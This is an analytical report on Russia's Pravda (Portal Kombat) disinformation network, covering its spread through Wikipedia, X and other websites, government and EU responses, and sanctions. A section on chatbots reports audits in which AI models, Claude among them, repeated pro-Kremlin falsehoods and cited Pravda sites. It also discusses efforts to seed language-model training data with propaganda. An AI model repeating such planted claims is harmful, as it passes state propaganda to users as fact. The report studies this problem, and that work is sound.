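VIGINUM had found one Wikipedia article that cited the network. In March 2025, DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reported the results of a Wikipedia search by CheckFirst, which found 1,907 links to the wider network on 1,672 pages in 44 languages. Almost four in five were on the Russian and Ukrainian versions, with 133 on the English one and 28 on the French. The most common destination was crimea-news[.]com, the old Crimean portal, and many other links led to the early portals for Ukrainian towns, so most of the links did not lead to the "pravda" sites.

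DFRLab suggests that somebody used these sources strategically to shape the historical record. The data do not show who added the links or whether the statements they supported were false. Many Wikipedia editors may have mistaken the portals for the local newspapers they resembled. On the Ukrainian Wikipedia, articles with such links often documented Russian military losses, which a pro-Kremlin campaign would have little reason to promote.

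CheckFirst also found 153 Community Notes that mentioned the network's sites. X users write these notes to correct or add context to posts. Most cited the sites to debunk a claim or point out its Russian origin, so they are poor evidence of the network's influence. CheckFirst's own summary, *“Pravda” Network* (2025), contrasts the notes with 2,018 posts promoting news-pravda[.]com that the company collected in a little over two months, and concludes that the notes covered only a small fraction of the material. That is probably true, but the researchers did not check how many of those posts had a note.

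*Link by link* (2025), by the think tank Institute for Strategic Dialogue, identified 919 outside websites that had linked to a Pravda article between July 2024 and July 2025. Analysts read one page from each of the 303 English-language sites and found that 81% treated the article as a credible source, while 3% explained that it came from a Russia-aligned operation. More than three quarters of the sites published mainly commentary, but well-known news outlets such as The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes also linked to the network without a warning.

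These links are the clearest evidence that the network reaches people outside its own small audience. ISD recorded how each page presented the source, not whether the information was false, so its coding does not show how much harm followed. For example, a journalist who links to a translated TASS report for a Russian minister's exact words may have quoted the minister correctly despite choosing a bad source. The links may also help the sites indirectly, since search engines treat a link as a sign of trust even when the linking page criticizes the site.

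### Chatbots

A chatbot can pick up the network's claims from the text used to train its large language model (LLM) or from a web search it runs while preparing an answer. The American Sunlight Project uses the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with articles so that chatbots will pick up their claims.

NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) brought the idea to a wide audience in March 2025. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false narratives that the network had spread and reported that the chatbots repeated them in 33% of cases (Shumlianskyi, 2025, *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda*). NewsGuard chose questions about known falsehoods, so the test does not measure how often ordinary users would encounter the network's claims in chatbot answers.

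In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters, and for mixing answers that repeated a falsehood with answers that flagged it. In April 2025 they ran their own test in Britain and Switzerland, putting 13 prompts to four chatbots four times in each country. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four cited one in support of a false claim.

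All 34 citations came in response to narrow questions, either NewsGuard's or ones the researchers had modelled on obscure Pravda stories. Questions about three broad, widely debunked claims produced no citations. The researchers therefore attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. They found little evidence of grooming, which they argue would have led chatbots to cite the network on all kinds of questions if it had succeeded.

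The results are good evidence that the problem was limited to unusual questions, at least for those chatbots, which newer models have since replaced. They are weaker evidence about the operators' intent. A network that copies 18,000 items a day will fill many data voids whether or not anyone has targeted them, so the two explanations are compatible. The 416 answers also come from only 13 prompts, a small sample of possible questions.

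Later tests have given mixed results. In April 2026, NewsGuard tested the free version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, on ten pro-Kremlin falsehoods. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) reports that the chatbot repeated a false claim in three of 20 answers to questions in the style of typical users, half of them neutral and half assuming that the claim was true. Across the audit, Claude cited the French, Finnish and Slovak Pravda sites. In one answer, it confirmed an invented report that 450 Ukrainians a month were dying trying to cross the Tisza river to avoid the draft. NewsGuard sees a sharp deterioration since its earlier audits, but three answers are too few to establish a trend.

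NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) described a test conducted with NewsGuard, using 30 questions about recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The chatbots did well, but the AI summaries above search results called for more caution, depending on the product. The test covered propaganda from three countries, so it does not directly measure the Pravda network's influence.

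The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) assesses the risk of disinformation on news sites. Its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found in October that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of those cases and Mistral in 20%. The 70% rate is high because GDI deliberately looked for data voids and asked only about claims that mainstream media had barely covered, so it does not contradict NPR's result.

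GDI also tried blocking 191 sites from Claude's searches. The block reduced the number of answers whose search results included those sites from 30 of 34 to one. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but it suggests that blocking known sites may not be enough when no reliable source has covered the subject.

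### Training data

There is less evidence on whether language models are trained on the network's content. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train language models, held about 40,000 pages from the English-language Pravda site by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Each monthly release of the archive contains roughly two billion items, so even if all the Pravda pages were in a single release, they would make up only about one in 50,000 items. The proportion would be higher among pages on a subject that few other sites cover.

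DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned these pages, because the training data of the model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, ended in December 2023, before the network had published most of its articles. DFRLab instead gave the model the opening sentence of other texts to see whether it would complete them. The model reproduced almost word for word an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. DFRLab could not get it to reproduce anything from RRN, the Doppelgänger campaign's site, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

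DFRLab nonetheless predicts that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly skew" future models' answers on subjects important to Russian foreign policy. The RRN result casts doubt on this, since a page can be in the archive without leaving a detectable trace in a model. Developers can also remove such pages before training, as those of *TildeOpen LLM* did with the Pravda network's domains.

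## How governments and the press responded

VIGINUM had no power to block the sites, whose servers were in Russia. The French government first responded by publicizing the network, and the European Union added sanctions 17 months later, but neither measure took the sites offline.

### The announcement of 12 February 2024

Foreign ministers Stéphane Séjourné of France, Annalena Baerbock of Germany and Radosław Sikorski of Poland met near Paris to revive the Weimar Triangle, a forum their countries created in 1991. French diplomats briefed reporters on the 193 sites before the meeting. Séjourné told a joint press conference that the June European elections and the Paris Olympics made this "a period of vulnerability", and Baerbock spoke of "attacks on our democracy", according to Reuters' *European powers warn of spike in Russian propaganda before EU elections* (2024).

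French officials told Reuters that the sites had made few inroads, but that somebody seemed to be putting them in place to spread large amounts of harmful material later in the year. A French military official expected "an acceleration of different Russian actions" and gave this as the reason for speaking out then. Three days later, *Statements made by the Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs Spokesperson* (2024) described the disclosure as a precaution, meant to alert the French public before the European elections.

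The diplomats gave reporters the example of an article on one of the sites that day, headlined "That's enough!: France calls for radical measures against Zelenskiy". Its source was a post on X by a far-right opposition politician with pro-Russian leanings, so the headline passed off one politician's opinion as France's position.

In their ministers' joint declaration, the Weimar Triangle countries agreed to set up an "alert and response scheme" for foreign information manipulation and to work within the EU for more effective measures by online platforms (Weimar Triangle, 2024). The ministers did not explain how the scheme would work, and the declaration does not mention Portal Kombat.

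The platforms came up again when the three countries' ministers for European affairs met in France on 28 and 29 April, according to a second Weimar Triangle (2024) statement. VIGINUM had by then found 31 new sites, and Polish Radio reported that Jean-Noël Barrot, the French minister, called on the major social media platforms to block them. Blocking links on those platforms would not take the sites offline, and the network already had little reach on social media.

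The French foreign ministry also put a Russian translation of VIGINUM's first report on its website, which was sensible because most of the sites were for readers in Russia and Ukraine. The translation describes the network's claims as "manifestly" inaccurate or misleading, which is the French legal test for foreign digital interference. The English version uses "repeatedly" instead.

News reports from that week contain general Russian denials but no reply to VIGINUM's findings. Reuters noted that the Kremlin had repeatedly denied spreading false information, and that Russia's Security Council had dismissed similar accusations as absurd after the 2019 European elections.

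### What the press reported

The coverage was more accurate about the network's small audience than about who ran it. Modern Ghana's *French cyber experts reveal vast network* (2024), reprinted from the French broadcaster RFI, referred to "Moscow-based fake news sites". Cybersecurity Help's *France discovers pro-Russian propaganda network targeting Western Europe* said the network was "operating out of Moscow". VIGINUM's first report placed the servers in Russia without naming a city, and its second traced the sites to a company in Crimea. The journalists may have used "Moscow" to mean the Russian government, but VIGINUM had not shown that the government ran the sites either.

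Other outlets kept to the evidence. Computing's *France uncovers massive Russian disinformation campaign* quoted the report's phrase "a server located in Russia", but misprinted the sites' addresses with a full stop instead of a hyphen.

An Associated Press story carried by Newsday (2024) contained a more serious mistake. It said that VIGINUM had been monitoring "the alleged operation" since soon after the invasion, had traced it to Russian companies and state-affiliated entities, and had found a copy of the French foreign ministry's website. None of this is in the Portal Kombat report, for which VIGINUM studied the sites only from September 2023. The description fits RRN, the campaign of imitation websites that France had denounced the previous June. Readers would have concluded that VIGINUM had already tied Portal Kombat to the Russian state.

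*French security agency reveals Russian propaganda network* (2024), from the Alliance for Securing Democracy, an American think tank project, made the link to Russian intelligence look firmer than it was. Its summary mentioned "significant technical similarities" to the Inforos network and the American assessment that the GRU administers Inforos, but left out VIGINUM's admission that it could not formally establish a direct link.

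Ministers and officials warned that the network was meant to influence the coming elections. RFI attributed this warning to VIGINUM's report, but VIGINUM's analysis was about the war in Ukraine and did not discuss the European vote.

Most of these outlets conveyed that few people read the sites. Reuters reported the officials' remark about "few inroads" without giving figures. Euronews and RFI repeated VIGINUM's average of about 31,000 visits. RFI called this limited success, though its wording makes the figure look like the total for all five "pravda" sites. The Associated Press story gave no audience figures, but it quoted French officials calling Russian messages on X and on sites such as Sputnik "massive in scope", which a hurried reader could easily take as a description of Portal Kombat.

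### The European Union's sanctions

On 15 July 2025, the EU put Shevchenko and TigerWeb on a sanctions list created by Regulation 2024/2642 of October 2024. The regulation is separate from the EU's older sanctions over the war in Ukraine and covers Russian "destabilising activities", including information manipulation. Implementing Regulation 2025/1444 added nine people and six organizations to the list, bringing the total to 47 people and 15 organizations.

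An EU sanctions listing freezes any assets the target has in the EU and forbids anyone there to provide it with money or economic resources, directly or indirectly. Shevchenko also may not enter or travel through the EU (EEAS, *Russian hybrid threats*, 2025). These measures have the most effect when the target has money, customers or suppliers in Europe. There is no public evidence that TigerWeb had any of these in 2025, and it used a Russian hosting company. If its portals still carried Google advertising, as some once did, the ban would at least stop an EU company from paying TigerWeb.

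The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2642 concerning restrictive measures* (2025) gives the reasons for both listings. They are brief and draw a good deal on the French report. The Council writes that Portal Kombat "disseminates pro-Russian content and targets several Western countries, including France", a phrase from VIGINUM's summary with only the verb forms changed.

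But the Council also made two claims that VIGINUM had not. It wrote that TigerWeb "runs" or "operates" Portal Kombat, whereas VIGINUM had left open whether the company was working for someone else. It also held Shevchenko responsible for carrying out and supporting policies "attributable to the Government of the Russian Federation".

Public evidence supports the claim that TigerWeb handles the technical operation of the sites. By July 2025, DFRLab and CheckFirst had added advertising codes and a shared article-delivery system to the evidence VIGINUM had found earlier in site footers and an email address. None of this evidence shows whether TigerWeb also decides the network's purpose.

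The link to the Russian government depends on how strictly one reads the Council's phrase. Some version of it appears in 12 of the 15 entries, including the one for a pro-Russian blogger in Australia, so it is partly standard legal wording. In a loose reading, it covers anyone who promotes Russian policy by manipulating information, including a network that copies state media around the clock. A strict reading implies that TigerWeb was carrying out a state task, but the Council cites no contract, payment or official's name to support this.

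The Council was more specific about others on the same list. It said that a GRU officer named Aleksey Shavrov paid for articles in European media, and that the GRU gave financial support to a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise. In November 2026, the EU sanctioned the Social Design Agency, the Moscow firm behind RRN, and 24 of its employees under the same regime. Martin (2026) reported in *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor* that this time the EU alleged the firm's major operations needed the approval of Sergey Kiriyenko, a senior Kremlin official. The Council may have unpublished intelligence on TigerWeb, but the public evidence that TigerWeb took orders from the state was hardly stronger in July 2025 than in February 2024.

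Ukraine had not sanctioned TigerWeb or Shevchenko by April 2026, according to DFRLab, although many of the sites target Ukrainians. Four months later, a Ukrainian state body was describing the company's role in the network as confirmed, LB.ua reported.

The available evidence does not show that Britain has sanctioned TigerWeb, but it is incomplete. Willkie's *UK and EU impose joint sanctions targeting Russian cyber networks* (2026), a law firm's summary of a July 2026 package, mentions GRU officers and people associated with the Russian media company Rybar, but not TigerWeb. However, it does not name all 24 people and organizations that Britain sanctioned that day. A November 2025 copy of OpenSanctions' database page *Tigerweb* shows only EU measures, but the page draws on the EU's list, so it cannot rule out others.

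### Why the sites stayed online

The sanctions on TigerWeb do not require anyone to block its websites. In their April 2026 study for DFRLab, Iryna Adam and Valentin Châtelet explain that member states handle content blocking themselves, so an EU decision does not always lead to action in each country. They found that the Pravda sites were still easy to access in the EU.

The EU's experience with RT, the Russian state broadcaster, suggests that blocking the Pravda network would have helped only partly. The EU banned RT in March 2022, and several internet providers block its main address. By April 2026, the RT and Sputnik websites no longer appeared in Google searches, and their social media accounts were closed to users in the EU. But RT had registered another address, swentr[.]site, within days of the ban, and it still worked throughout the EU four years later. The Pravda network could easily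 do the same, since it had already moved its international editions to a new domain in 2024.

The network also helps banned outlets get around the restrictions. Its five most used sources in March 2026 were TASS, RIA Novosti, Lenta, Komsomolskaya Pravda and RT. The EU had restricted RIA Novosti, Lenta and RT. It had also sanctioned the director general of TASS and a correspondent of Komsomolskaya Pravda, but DFRLab reports no EU ban on either outlet. A reader in Germany who cannot open RT's main site can therefore still read translations of its articles on a Pravda site.

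Adam and Châtelet's main example is less convincing on this point. On 3 February 2026, nine Telegram channels and 20 Pravda sites spread a story about a phone call in which Volodymyr Zelenskyy supposedly told the Belgian prime minister, Bart De Wever, that the situation at the front was "catastrophic". No government or other news outlet confirmed the call, and DFRLab concluded that it probably never happened. The posts cited Radio Prima, a local Belgian entertainment station that is not under sanctions, so better enforcement against Russian state media would not have stopped the story. The example does show how quickly the network can spread a doubtful story in ten or so languages.

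Search engines, registrars and hosting companies can act against the sites more directly, but there is little record of them doing so. DFRLab mentions that Google removed RT and Sputnik from its results but mentions no similar step against the Pravda sites. Reg.ru, the Russian company that hosted the sites VIGINUM examined, has little reason to act on a French report or an EU listing.

In 2024, the US Department of Justice seized web domains that it linked to the Social Design Agency, according to Martin. An American company runs the central registry for ".com" addresses, so a US court could in principle order the seizure of news-pravda[.]com. The EU regime also allows bans on transactions involving servers and network equipment. Such a ban would matter more if the network depended on European suppliers, but its known servers are in Russia.

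### Whether publicity helps

The French government justified the exposure by arguing that people can defend themselves better against a campaign they know about. *Russian disinformation* (2024), a brochure from the same month by the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs, argued that European governments had to "anticipate, monitor, characterize and condemn" such operations before the June elections. The ministry's spokesperson added that VIGINUM published its data to encourage democratic debate and to help partners and civil society analyse the interference.

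VIGINUM's annex listed the addresses of the sites, which gave DFRLab and CheckFirst a starting point for their own work. Journalists also took up the subject, including Katić and Jevtović, who investigated the network in the Western Balkans. The developers of the language model TildeOpen removed the network's domains from their training data, which they could do only because the domains had been identified. The EU's listing of TigerWeb borrowed a phrase from the French report, which is further evidence that the report mattered in Brussels.

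The obvious objection is that three foreign ministers told a large audience about websites that hardly anyone was reading. None of the officials quoted that week raised it, although they themselves remarked on the network's "few inroads". The ministers' attention could also help the operators. If TigerWeb has a client, it could cite the denunciation in Paris as better evidence of its work than a Telegram channel with 119 subscribers.

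It is hard to tell whether the announcement brought the sites more readers. Their traffic was higher in 2025 than in 2023, but the network had added dozens of editions in the meantime. To avoid sending people there, VIGINUM printed the addresses in a form that does not work as a link and advised caution in visiting them.

Another doubt is whether exposure changes what the operators do. EDMO concluded in April 2024 that Russian propaganda keeps spreading "even when uncovered", and Viktorov argued in 2026 that systems like TigerWeb's can adapt after exposure. Neither argued against exposing such networks, and EDMO published its own findings about the new sites even though its members thought they had very little impact. DFRLab argues that governments must follow exposure with sanctions that every member state and platform applies consistently. The French ministry's stated aim was to warn the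 public, and a warning can work even if the sites stay online.

Exposing the network had poor results among people who publish links. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's sample of English-language websites that linked to the network between July 2024 and July 2025 included many that treated it as a credible source and very few that warned their readers. Some of those writers may never have heard of Portal Kombat, and others may not have recognised it under the name Pravda. A press conference is a poor way to reach them when they are choosing a source. An up-to-date list of the network's addresses, built into the software that editors, search engines and AI developers already use, would warn more of the people who need it and give the network less publicity.
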